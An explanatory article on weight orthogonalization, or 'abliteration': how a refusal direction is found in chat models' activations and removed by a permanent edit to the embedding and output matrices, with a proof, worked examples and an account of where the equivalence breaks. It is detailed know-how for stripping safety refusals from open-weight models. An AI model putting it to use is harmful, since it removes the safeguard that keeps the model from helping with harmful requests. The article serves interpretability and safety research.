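# Weight orthogonalization: removing refusal from a language model by a permanent, training-free edit

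## What is refusal in a chat model, and what is a refusal direction?

Weight orthogonalization, popularly called abliteration, changes a language model's parameters without further training so that the model largely stops refusing requests. Someone with access to the parameters finds a single direction in the model's internal state that is associated with refusal, then edits every matrix that adds to that state so that none of them can add anything along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described the method as part of a study of how refusal works inside chat models.

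### How a chat model comes to refuse

Refusal is a chat model's trained habit of declining requests it treats as harmful, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Developers add this habit after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text but doesn't give it a settled habit of turning requests down.

The simplest way to teach a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts together with the replies the model should give, and adjusts the parameters to make those replies more probable. For a prompt p and a target reply made of tokens y₁, y₂, … (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the sum of −log π(yₜ | p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where π is the probability the model assigns to the next token. Less probable target tokens add more to this sum. When some of the prompts are harmful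 and their target replies are refusals, the model learns to refuse other prompts of the same kind. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that a training mix with about 5% refusal examples is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. Developers usually follow this with further rounds of training on judgements of which replies are better.

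Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests still comply with some of them, and they also refuse some harmless requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. Partly for these reasons, safety training no longer aims only at flat refusal. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe-completion training. This method aims for a safe answer where one is possible and puts less weight on a yes-or-no decision about the request. The models in which Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction all predate this change.

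### What open weights let a user do

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and change. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put such models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

With a closed model, a user sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. The developer loses these controls once the parameters are on someone else's computer. A developer can ship a filter with an open-weight model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can trivially switch it off. The remaining safeguard is the behaviour trained into the parameters, chiefly refusal, and users can tamper with that too. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lists two kinds of tampering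 that only open weights permit: changing the parameters, and changing the model's internal state while it runs. Weight orthogonalization changes the parameters to reproduce the effect of a particular change to the internal state.

A fine-tuning attack also removes refusal, but it does so through further gradient training on example conversations in which the model complies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to try.

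### The residual stream

Most current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each. The vector typically has about 4,000 entries in a model with 7 billion parameters. This vector, which the model updates layer by layer, is called the residual stream, and its value at a given point is called an activation.

The embedding, a lookup table with one row per token, supplies the starting value. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two modules. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP module (a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each token's vector separately. Each module computes a new vector from the stream and adds it to what is already there. For token i at layer l:

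x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + Attn⁽ˡ⁾(x₁⁽ˡ⁾, …, xᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

xᵢ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + MLP⁽ˡ⁾(x̃ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾)

Here x̃ is the stream between the layer's attention and its MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

In both formulas, modules only add to the residual stream, so the activation at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of everything the modules have added so far. In the standard design, each module ends by multiplying by a matrix. Those matrices and the embedding matrix are the writing matrices, and everything added to the stream passes through them. An edit to these weights can therefore replace an intervention on the activations.

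### Directions, dot products and projections

Researchers have repeatedly found that a concept corresponds to a direction in a language model's activation space. With sentiment, for example, the more positive the text, the further its activation lies along one direction. The activation vector has thousands of dimensions, and the rest of it carries other information.

The tool for measuring "how far along" is the dot product. Multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. If one of them, r, has length one (a unit vector), then the dot product rᵀx is the distance that x extends in the direction of r. Two numbers per vector are enough to see it. Take r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and x = (2, 1). Then

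rᵀx = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

So x reaches 2 units along r. The projection of x onto r is that distance times r, or r rᵀx = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting the projection from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The subtraction removes x's component along r and leaves its component perpendicular to r unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction using difference-in-means, a technique that had worked well for other concepts in earlier research. They ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded the activations, and subtracted the mean activation on the harmless prompts from the mean on the harmful ones. Suppose, again with two numbers, that the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). Requests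 for an explosives recipe and a phishing email differ in many ways, as do requests for a poem and a cake recipe. Averaging over many prompts tends to cancel these differences and leave what distinguishes the harmful set from the harmless one.

The calculation yields one candidate vector per layer and token position. The relevant positions are the fixed template tokens that follow the user's instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole request. The researchers tested the candidates on separate validation prompts and kept the one whose removal best suppressed refusal. That vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction, r.

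Removal here means directional ablation. While the model runs, every activation x in the residual stream gives way to

x − r rᵀx,

which is the subtraction from the worked example. It takes place at every layer, before and after the attention module, and at every token, in the prompt and in the reply alike. Doing it once would not be enough, because a later module could add the component back. Ablation also differs from subtracting a fixed amount of r. A fixed subtraction takes the same step from every activation, and one that began with little along r ends up with a negative amount. Ablation brings them all to zero.

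### Where the finding came from

The work that led to the refusal direction began in late 2023, when Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso tried to find the individual parts of Llama 2 7B Chat that produce refusal. They were in a research programme for newcomers to AI safety, with Nina Rimsky as their mentor. Arditi, who posts on the forum LessWrong as andyrdt, published the results on 8 December 2023 as *Refusal mechanisms: initial experiments with Llama-2-7b-chat*.

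The two researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, stored its activations, then ran it on a harmless prompt with some of the stored values swapped in. If the model now refuses, the swapped part is enough to cause refusal. The prompts were 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions of the form "Tell me how to make a …", ending in a weapon or in something like a pie, so that nearly everything but the harmfulness stayed fixed. They measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" as the first word of the reply minus its score for "Sure". Most of the effect came from six attention heads (the parallel components of an attention module), all acting at one template token just after the instruction. When the researchers swapped in the output of those six heads and doubled it, the model declined to explain how to make a pie. It still identified the question as being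 about a pie, which suggested to the researchers that the model represents the task and its harmfulness separately.

In the reverse experiment, damping the six heads did not stop the model from refusing harmful requests, so it must have had other routes to refusal. The researchers also computed a single "refusal direction", the average difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting this direction from the residual stream did suppress refusal.

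Arditi and Obeso continued this work in a second research programme, with Aaquib Syed joining them and Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervising. More patching gave them a rough outline of a circuit, but they learned little from it and began studying directions instead of components. Arditi then found that ablating one direction was enough to bypass refusal, and he devised the version that edits the weights. The group announced the result on 27 April 2024 in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June and published it in the main track of NeurIPS 2024, a major machine-learning conference.

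The paper covers 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model, the researchers found a direction whose ablation suppressed refusal of harmful requests. This breadth is important because the 2023 experiments covered only one model and essentially one sentence.

### Making a model refuse harmless requests

If the direction drives refusal, adding it should have the opposite effect to removing it. For the forum post, the group tested this on 128 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests. They measured the average component along r in activations on harmful prompts. They then set the component to that average on the harmless prompts, at all token positions but only at the layer the direction came from. The models began to refuse. For example, Gemma 7B declined a request for five books about machine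 learning, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. The paper reports the same pattern across its 13 models.

The group called this half of the finding unsurprising. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had found that adding a "harmfulness" direction to the model Vicuna 13B raised refusal of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points. Later experiments also increased refusal, but by varying amounts. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) got Llama 3 8B to refuse 100% of a set of harmless instructions by adding a refusal direction at its most effective layer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found large increases in Llama models, moderate ones in Qwen and small ones in Gemma.

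The difference between harmful and harmless prompts along r is, by itself, only a correlation, because the model might represent the difference without using it. Ablation provides stronger evidence, since removing the direction reduces refusal. But the edit could also reduce refusal by damaging something the model needs for any sensible reply, since a model that produces gibberish does not refuse either. The addition test provides evidence against this explanation. Adding the same vector makes a working model decline to name five books, in fluent prose and with a moral justification, which we would not expect if ablation had only damaged the model's general ability to reply.

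The addition test can show that something is sufficient for refusal, but not that it is necessary. Swapping in the six heads of Llama 2 was enough to cause refusal, yet the model still refused without them. The paper's title claims that the direction mediates refusal, meaning that harmful requests lead to refusal through r. That claim makes sense only if the removal and addition tests both succeed with the same vector. For the forum post, the group chose r purely by how well removing it suppressed refusal, so the choice didn't guarantee that adding it would induce refusal. The paper's selection procedure also screened out candidates that failed to induce refusal, which makes its addition test a little less independent of the removal test.

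The claim that r "mediates" refusal is narrower than it may sound. The group said they did not know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal. The claim also allows for other directions that mediate refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of them.

### Harm, danger or refusal?

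The name "refusal direction" is used for convenience. Arditi and colleagues warn that the vector may instead represent "harm" or "danger", or no concept that has a name. Difference-in-means cannot separate harm from refusal, because it compares harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a well-trained chat model refuses the harmful ones and answers the rest. The difference between the averages could therefore reflect either. The two interventions do not settle the question, because a model that came to represent a request for book titles as dangerous would also refuse it.

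Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template that follows it. Activations for accepted harmful requests mostly resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the end of the template. The models therefore appear to represent harmfulness first and refusal a few tokens later. Consistent with this, omitting the closing template tokens cut Llama 3's refusal of harmful instructions from 96% to 58.9%.

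Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at one position and a refusal direction at the other. Adding either one can make a model refuse harmless requests, though on Llama 2 and Qwen2 the harmfulness direction does so much less often. The two directions hardly overlap. On Llama 2 their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length one, averages about 0.1. To show that the directions also have different effects, the researchers attached a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". When they pushed harmful requests *against* the refusal direction, the models still answered that the request could cause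 harm.

This makes the name "refusal direction" look more accurate than Arditi and colleagues assumed, because they took their activations from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues find that activations mostly represent refusal. It also suggests that a model that has lost its refusal direction may still detect harm but not act on it. However, the evidence comes from three fairly small models and from steering, which is a milder intervention than ablation at every layer.

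The refusal direction may also depend on different information in different model families. In a single-author preprint, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the internal state between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B. Refusal in that model depended on a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all on the wider set of moral concepts the model uses to distinguish right from wrong. A less thorough check on a Llama model suggested that its refusal depends on broad moral content.

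Researchers also disagree about when the direction appears. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and found that harmful and harmless prompts already differed along them in the corresponding base models, the versions before any safety training. This would mean that safety training mostly connects an existing signal to a new behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson computed a direction from the OLMo-3 base model itself and compared it with the one in the finished chat model. The cosine similarity was only 0.155, which is above the upper end of chance for comparable vectors (about 0.07) but far below 1, and it did not grow over the last stretch of pretraining. He concludes that post-training builds the direction largely afresh. The two results may be compatible, because base-model activations can differ along the chat model's direction even when they differ mainly along another,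 and OLMo-3 was not among the original 13 models. The procedure is the same under either account, because difference-in-means needs only the finished chat model to produce the vector that the weight edit removes.

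## Why does editing the weights give the same result as editing the activations?

Directional ablation needs special software to interrupt the running model after every addition to the residual stream and subtract the component along r. Weight orthogonalization builds that subtraction into the weights with a single edit, after which the model runs on ordinary software. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) use the two methods interchangeably and call them mathematically identical in effect. They note that the methods belong to different threat models, since ablation requires control over the running model, while the edit is a lasting change to the weights.

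Weight orthogonalization gives exactly the same result as editing the activations because it alters only the last step of each module, where a single matrix multiplication produces the vector that the module adds to the stream. In a network with dozens of layers and many nonlinear steps, changes to weights and changes to activations generally match only approximately. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive a correspondence between the two that holds to first order, meaning that it is accurate for small changes and gets worse as they grow.

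### From erasing an output to editing a matrix

Just before that last step, the module has computed an inner vector z. In an attention module, z holds the combined results of the heads. In an MLP, it holds the values of the individual neurons. The module multiplies z by its writing matrix W and adds the product, Wz, to the stream. The part of this output along r is r rᵀWz, so erasing it leaves

Wz − r rᵀ(Wz) = (W − r rᵀW) z.

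Only the brackets have moved. The left side is an operation on the module's output, which someone would have to repeat for every token. On the right, nothing inside the brackets depends on the prompt, so it can be worked out in advance and stored as a new matrix:

W′ = W − r rᵀW.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) also argue that the writing step and the removal of a component that follows it are both linear, so they combine into one matrix.

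In their forum post, Arditi and colleagues already described ablation as erasing each component's contribution along r as the component writes it, which is the left side of the equation above. When a reader asked whether doing this through the weights was new, Arditi answered that he wasn't sure. He thought of it as "just a nice trick" and said the conceptual leap from ablation was "not a big one". He pointed to work by Belrose and colleagues on gender and parts of speech for earlier examples of erasing a concept to study it.

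Each column of W is a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream, and Wz is a sum of these columns weighted by the entries of z. The edit removes each column's component along r, so no weighted sum of the new columns can have a component along r.

*SWEET* (2026) uses this property to make models depend less on misleading features when they reason, rather than to remove refusal. It edits only selected neurons and attention heads. For any input, an edited unit's output has no component along the chosen direction and is otherwise unchanged. But the unselected units can still write along that direction, so the stream as a whole may still have a component along it. To reproduce directional ablation, the edit has to cover every component that writes to the stream.

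### What the edit has to cover

In a standard transformer, that means the token embedding matrix and every layer's attention output matrix and MLP output matrix. A model with 32 layers has 65 such matrices. In the embedding matrix, the edit removes the component along r from each token's starting vector. Some older designs also add a learned vector for each token's position in the text, and those vectors need the same edit.

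Arditi and colleagues include output biases in the list. A bias is a fixed vector b that some modules add after the matrix multiplication, and its edited version is b′ = b − r rᵀb. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a bias can be folded into the weights as an extra column whose input is always one. The formula for W therefore covers biases too.

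Attention heads need no separate edit either, because editing the whole attention output matrix edits every head. Elhage and colleagues show that this matrix splits into one block of columns per head, and that each head adds its result to the residual stream independently.

A mixture-of-experts model has more matrices to edit because each layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small router selects which experts process each token. Yamaguchi and colleagues edited each expert's matrix separately in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model of this kind from OpenAI, using the same r throughout. The same algebra applies because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, so if none of those outputs has a component along r, the sum has none either.

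The edit does not change the matrices that read from the stream, such as those that determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on. These matrices can still respond to a component along r, but the stream they read no longer contains one.

### The proof

Let P = I − r rᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Then Px is x without its component along r, and the edited matrix is PW. The proof uses the facts that P distributes over sums, so P(x + y) = Px + Py, and that Px = x if x has no component along r.

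Suppose the model runs twice on the same prompt. The ablated run uses the original parameters and applies P to the stream after every addition. The edited run has no intervention on the stream, but every writing matrix W has been replaced by PW and every output bias b by Pb. The claim is that the two streams contain exactly the same vectors at every stage and for every token, and that none of these vectors has a component along r. This can be proved by induction, by showing that the claim is true at the start and that if it is true before a module, it is still true after it.

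The original embedding gives each token a vector e, which the ablated run immediately turns into Pe. The edited embedding already contains Pe, so the two streams agree at the start, and neither has a component along r.

Next, suppose the streams agree just before some module. Call the shared vector at one token x, with rᵀx = 0. An attention module also reads the vectors of earlier tokens, but those agree too, because the claim covers every token. So the module receives the same input in both runs. Everything inside it up to its last matrix is also the same in both, so it arrives at the same inner vector z. In the ablated run the stream becomes

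P(x + Wz + b) = Px + PWz + Pb = x + PWz + Pb,

where the last step uses Px = x. In the edited run it becomes

x + (PW)z + Pb.

These are equal, and their sum has no component along r because none of the three terms has one. The claim therefore holds for the stream at the next module's input, and the same step can be repeated for every module up to the last.

The two methods give identical next-token probabilities if the model computes them from the stream with a separate matrix that neither method alters. With the same random draws, both runs then choose the same token and use it as input for the next step, so the replies match word for word, at least in exact arithmetic. The argument also assumes that a module's output joins the stream directly after the writing matrix, which is not true of post-norm models.

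### Why the nonlinear steps do no harm

Between the stream and z, the module first normalises its input, dividing the vector by a measure of its size. An attention head then converts scores into proportions, and an MLP passes its values through a nonlinear function. The proof requires only that these steps produce the same result from the same input.

The effect of an edit depends on which matrix is changed. Adila and colleagues analyse a common MLP design with three matrices, two that read from the residual stream and one that writes to it. A change to either reading matrix passes through the nonlinear function, so its effect on the output has a simple form only when the change is small. A change ΔW to the writing matrix comes after that function, so it alters the output by exactly ΔW z, where z is the writing matrix's input, however large the change is.

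The proof also holds when the activations inside a module have a component along r. Normalisation usually ends by multiplying each entry by a learned factor, which can create a component along r that the input lacked. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (0.8, −0.6) has no component along r. If the learned factors are 1 and 2, it becomes (0.8, −1.2), whose dot product with r is 0.48 − 0.96 = −0.48. This happens identically in the two runs, and both edits keep anything the module would then write along r out of the stream.

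The proof only requires the residual stream to be additive, though people who work on these models often call it "linear". *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University website, argues that "additive" is the better description. Adding a vector v at one layer does not simply shift the activations at later layers by v, or by any simple function of v, because every module in between responds nonlinearly to the change.

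The proof shows that the edited model and the ablated model are equivalent, but not how far either departs from the *original* model, whose modules read a stream that still contains r and may therefore compute something quite different. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model stops refusing and whether it can still do arithmetic. Because of the equivalence, an experiment on one method is also evidence about the other, as long as the model meets the proof's assumptions.

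### Why the embedding cannot be left out

The embedding matters even though it holds only one fixed vector per token, and a single word like "make" gives the model little information about whether a request is harmful. The induction starts from that vector. If it has a component along r, the claim is false before the first module, and no later module corrects this.

In an ordinary transformer, a later module could remove a component along r from the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a kind of memory, where what one layer adds stays until another layer deletes it. They saw hints that some heads and neurons delete information by reading a component and writing its negative. Edited modules cannot do this along r, because they cannot write anything in that direction. If someone edited all the modules but not the embedding, each token's original component along r would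 therefore pass through the whole model unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to every earlier writing matrix. Adila and colleagues consider a simplified layer that takes x to x + W₂F(x), where F is the nonlinear part. Changing W₂ leaves the term x unchanged, whereas an intervention on the layer's output acts on both x and W₂F(x). Ablation at layer 20 can thus remove everything the embedding and the first 19 layers have written along r. Editing layer 20's weights can't, so the weight method has to prevent the embedding and each earlier layer from writing along r.

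This difference also means that the equivalence holds only for ablation at every layer. Arditi said in the forum discussion that the ablation matters only within a narrow range of layers, and that the group applied it everywhere because that was clean and simple. If they had ablated only within that range, the early modules would still have read and used the component along r before it was removed. In general, no edit to the writing matrices reproduces this exactly, because stopping the early matrices from writing along r also removes the component that the early modules would read.

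### A worked example

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, and there is one token and one module without a bias. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), the token's embedding be (2, 1), and the module's writing matrix W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1).

Ablation comes first. As in the earlier projection example, which used the same two vectors, it removes a component of 2 along r and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The module reads this vector. Say that its nonlinear steps turn it into the inner vector z = (1, 2), which is the input to W. Then

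Wz = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2, 3 × 1 + 1 × 2) = (5, 5),

and the stream becomes (0.8, −0.6) + (5, 5) = (5.8, 4.4). Its dot product with r is 3.48 + 3.52 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6), and the stream ends at (1.6, −1.2).

For the weight edit, the embedding table now holds (0.8, −0.6) from the beginning. To edit W, first find how far each of its columns extends along r:

rᵀW = (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1) = (3, 2).

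Multiplying r by this row gives r rᵀW, a matrix with the rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). Subtracting it from W gives W′, with the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). The module reads (0.8, −0.6), as it did under ablation, so it again arrives at z = (1, 2). Now

W′z = (−0.8 × 1 + 0.8 × 2, 0.6 × 1 − 0.6 × 2) = (0.8, −0.6),

and the stream ends at (0.8, −0.6) + (0.8, −0.6) = (1.6, −1.2), the same vector as before.

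In the unedited model, the module would have received (2, 1) instead of (0.8, −0.6) and might have computed a different z. We can't predict that z from r alone.

In the same example, editing W but not the embedding leaves the stream's initial component along r in place. Both columns of W′, (−0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), are perpendicular to r, so the module can only add multiples of (0.8, −0.6). The stream starts at (2, 1), with a component of 2 along r, and that component is still 2 at the end, whatever the value of z.

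With only two dimensions, removing r leaves the module just one dimension to write in, so the edit looks drastic, but in a stream with 4,000 dimensions it leaves 3,999.

### Rank one, and no further change the second time

The edit subtracts r rᵀW, which is the column vector r multiplied by the row vector rᵀW. In the example these are (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 2). Every column of the subtracted matrix is a multiple of r and every row is a multiple of rᵀW, so the matrix has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. (If W's outputs have no component along r, the subtracted matrix is zero.) A writing matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but 8,000 numbers specify the change to it: 4,000 for r, which is the same for all the matrices, and 4,000 for that matrix's own rᵀW. The edit still changes nearly every entry in a real matrix, as it changed all four in the example.

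Applying the edit again does nothing. In the example,

rᵀW′ = (0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.8 × 0.6, 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6) = (0, 0),

so a second round would subtract zero. In general,

rᵀW′ = rᵀW − (rᵀr) rᵀW = 0,

because rᵀr = 1 for a vector of length one. This is why the procedure scales r before using it. With the unscaled vector (3, 4), which has length 5, the formula would subtract 25 times the component it should, and leave the matrix writing strongly in the opposite direction.

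Ablation at every layer relies on the same property. It applies P to the whole stream again and again, including the parts that went through P many modules ago, and the equivalence holds only because the repetitions have no effect. Weaker versions of the edit lose this. Glass and colleagues describe a version with a strength a between 0 and 1,

W′ = W − a r rᵀW,

which leaves each output with a fraction 1 − a of its component along r. It matches an intervention that weakens each module's contribution once, as the module writes it. It does not match one that weakens the accumulated stream after every module, because there the early contributions shrink over and over. In the example, the embedding contributes 2 along r and the module 7. At a = 0.5, the weight edit leaves 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, if z stays the same. Halving the stream after each addition leaves 1 from the embedding, then (1 + 7) / 2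 = 4. At a = 1 both come to zero.

### The smallest change that works

Many other edits, such as setting the whole matrix to zero, would also stop W from writing along r. Of all the matrices that write nothing along r, the W′ produced by weight orthogonalization is the closest to W, measured by the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

If a change δ to a column w of W leaves the new column with no component along r, then the component of δ along r must be −rᵀw. The part of δ perpendicular to r can be anything. By Pythagoras, the squared length of δ is (rᵀw)² plus the squared length of the perpendicular part, so δ is shortest when that part is zero. The smallest change is therefore δ = −r rᵀw, which is the change the edit makes to each column.

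In the example, the squared changes add up to 1.8² + 1.2² + 2.4² + 1.6² = 13, which is also 3² + 2². Setting every entry of W to zero would give a total of 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15. Keeping the first row, (1, 2), and replacing the second with (−0.75, −1.5) also makes both columns perpendicular to r, but raises the total to about 20.3.

By the Pythagorean theorem, W′z is also the closest vector to Wz that has no component along r, for any z. This is only a weak reason to expect little harm to the model's other abilities, because distance treats all changes of equal size alike, while later modules may be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. If r also carries information the model needs for harmless tasks, even the smallest edit that removes r will remove that information.

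### Subtracting a fixed vector instead

Instead of removing whatever component an activation has along r, someone could subtract the same amount, c r, from every activation at some layer. This too can become a permanent edit, but of a different kind. If the module that writes there produces Wz + b, subtracting c r gives

Wz + (b − c r),

so the matrix stays as it was and only the output bias changes. Glass and colleagues write that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into weights. That is true of the matrices, since no change to W can add the same vector for every z. A bias can hold the offset exactly, though many current models have no output biases, and someone would have to add one.

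The earlier difference-in-means example shows how far subtraction and ablation each shift harmless prompts. The average activations were (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, a difference of 5r, and their components along r were 6.4 and 1.4. Subtracting 5r with a bias moves the harmful average to (1, 1), where the harmless one was. But the bias applies to every prompt, so it also moves the harmless average to (−2, −3), which has a component of −3.6. Such activations may never have occurred in training. Ablation removes only the component each average already has, so it moves the harmful average by 6.4 and the harmless one by 1.4. Both end up at (0.16, −0.12) because they differed only along r.

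Subtraction had suppressed refusal in the 2023 experiments on Llama 2. But in the 2024 forum discussion, Arditi reported that the group had informally tried subtracting the refusal direction at particular layers and could not consistently bypass refusal while keeping the model coherent. He tentatively suggested that features come in different kinds. Sentiment ranges from very bad to very good, so pushing an activation in either direction makes sense. Refusal looks more like a switch. Adding the direction turns it on and removing the direction turns it off, but a negative amount may not correspond to anything the model uses.

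The weight edit can only remove refusal. It rescales the component along r that a module already writes, so even a version that amplifies r cannot induce a feature that isn't there, as Glass and colleagues point out. To make a model refuse to name five books about machine learning, one has to add the vector itself, and a permanent version of that would again go into a bias.

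## When does the equivalence break down?

The proof that the weight edit matches directional ablation rests on four assumptions. The edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream. It removes the same direction r from all of them, and it removes each matrix's whole component along r. Each matrix's output is then added to the stream unchanged.

Arditi and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their transformer equations, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so their version of the proof does not cover models that normalise a module's output.

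Later versions of the edit often break one or more of these assumptions, sometimes on purpose. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited older and newer releases from the same model families to find out whether refusal has become harder to remove. The edits leave the embedding unchanged, can use a different direction in each layer, and vary in strength with depth. Such an edit may still remove refusal well, but ablation experiments no longer show how well, so the edited model itself has to be tested.

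The numerical examples below and the arguments about layer-specific directions, experts, and shared embeddings are derived here from the proof, not taken from a source.

### Writing matrices that the edit misses

Young edited the attention and MLP output matrices but not the embedding. As the earlier worked example showed, a token's starting component along r then passes through the whole model unchanged. If the other three assumptions hold, the edit is still exactly equivalent to an intervention on the activations, but one that resets each activation's component along r to its value in the token's embedding, whereas ablation resets it to zero.

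This leftover may matter little for refusal. Arditi and colleagues took r from template tokens, which are the same for every prompt. The leftovers of those tokens are therefore also the same and cannot distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. The words of the instruction keep their own leftovers, which attention heads can read, but each is a fixed number that does not depend on the surrounding words.

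Newer designs have other writing matrices that the edit has to cover. Two Qwen models in Young's study use linear attention, a mechanism that needs less compute, in many of their layers, and Young edited its output matrix in those layers. Four models in the study also accept images. An image's starting vectors usually come from a separate image encoder, so editing the embedding table would not remove their component along r. This did not affect Young's results because he gave the models only text.

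The equivalence holds in mixture-of-experts models if the edit covers every expert. The router needs no edit. It receives the same residual stream in the ablated and edited runs, so it selects the same experts and gives them the same weights.

If the edit misses one expert, that expert still writes along r, but only for the tokens that the router sends to it. The amount written along r therefore depends on the prompt, and a test could miss it if its prompts rarely reach that expert. Some designs add an expert that processes every token, and that expert needs the edit too. Young's main comparison used only dense models, which have a single MLP per layer, so it did not test this case.

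### Different directions in different layers

Removing each layer's own difference-in-means direction from that layer's matrices breaks the equivalence. These directions differ between layers, so an earlier layer can still write along a later layer's direction.

Suppose we orthogonalize layer 1's weights against r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and layer 2's against r₂ = (0.8, 0.6), two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Layer 1 can then write only multiples of (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with r₂ is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the stream that layer 2 reads still has a component along r₂. Editing layer 2 changes only what layer 2 adds, while ablating r₂ at layer 2 would also have removed layer 1's contribution along r₂.

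With directions this close, at most 28% of the length of layer 1's output can lie along r₂. The example reaches that maximum because, in two dimensions, removing layer 1's direction leaves only one line along which the output can lie. In a stream with 4,000 dimensions, most of the output will usually be perpendicular to both directions. But dozens of layers each add their own leftover, and the directions of distant layers may be much further apart.

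The equivalence still holds for several directions if every writing matrix loses the same mutually perpendicular set. The proof is the same, with the projection P = I − r rᵀ replaced by one that removes all of them. Directions removed one after another need to be perpendicular, because removing one can otherwise restore part of another. With r₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and r₂ = (0.8, 0.6), removing r₁ from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Removing r₂ from that leaves about (0.58, −0.77), which again has a component along r₁, of −0.27. One method in Young's study removes up to four directions and makes them perpendicular first. It can still use a different set in each layer, and the edit is then not equivalent to ablating any one set throughout the model.

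### Partial strength

An edit of strength a multiplies the component along r that each module writes by 1 − a, as in the earlier half-strength example. When the strength varies from layer to layer, the stream's component along r is the sum of these scaled components, plus the embedding's contribution.

A strength above 1 reverses the sign of what a module writes along r. This can offset what remains from other components, but not for every prompt. Suppose the unedited embedding contributes 2 along r and a module would have written 7. At a strength of 1.2, the module writes −1.4 and the total is 0.6. If the same module would have written only 1 on another prompt, it now writes −0.2 and the total is 1.8. Ablation gives zero in both cases. Such an edit can be tuned to work on average over a set of prompts, but it does not remove the direction.

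Rounding also leaves a tiny remainder in a full-strength edit. Young ran the models in a 16-bit format that stores each number to two or three significant digits, so the columns of a stored W′ are only approximately perpendicular to r. This remainder is far smaller than the others described here, but it can change which token the model picks next when two are almost equally probable.

### Post-norm models

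A post-norm model normalises and rescales each module's output before adding it to the residual stream. The usual method divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry), then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Unlike the normalisation of a module's *input*, this step comes after the writing matrix, so the weight edit has no control over it.

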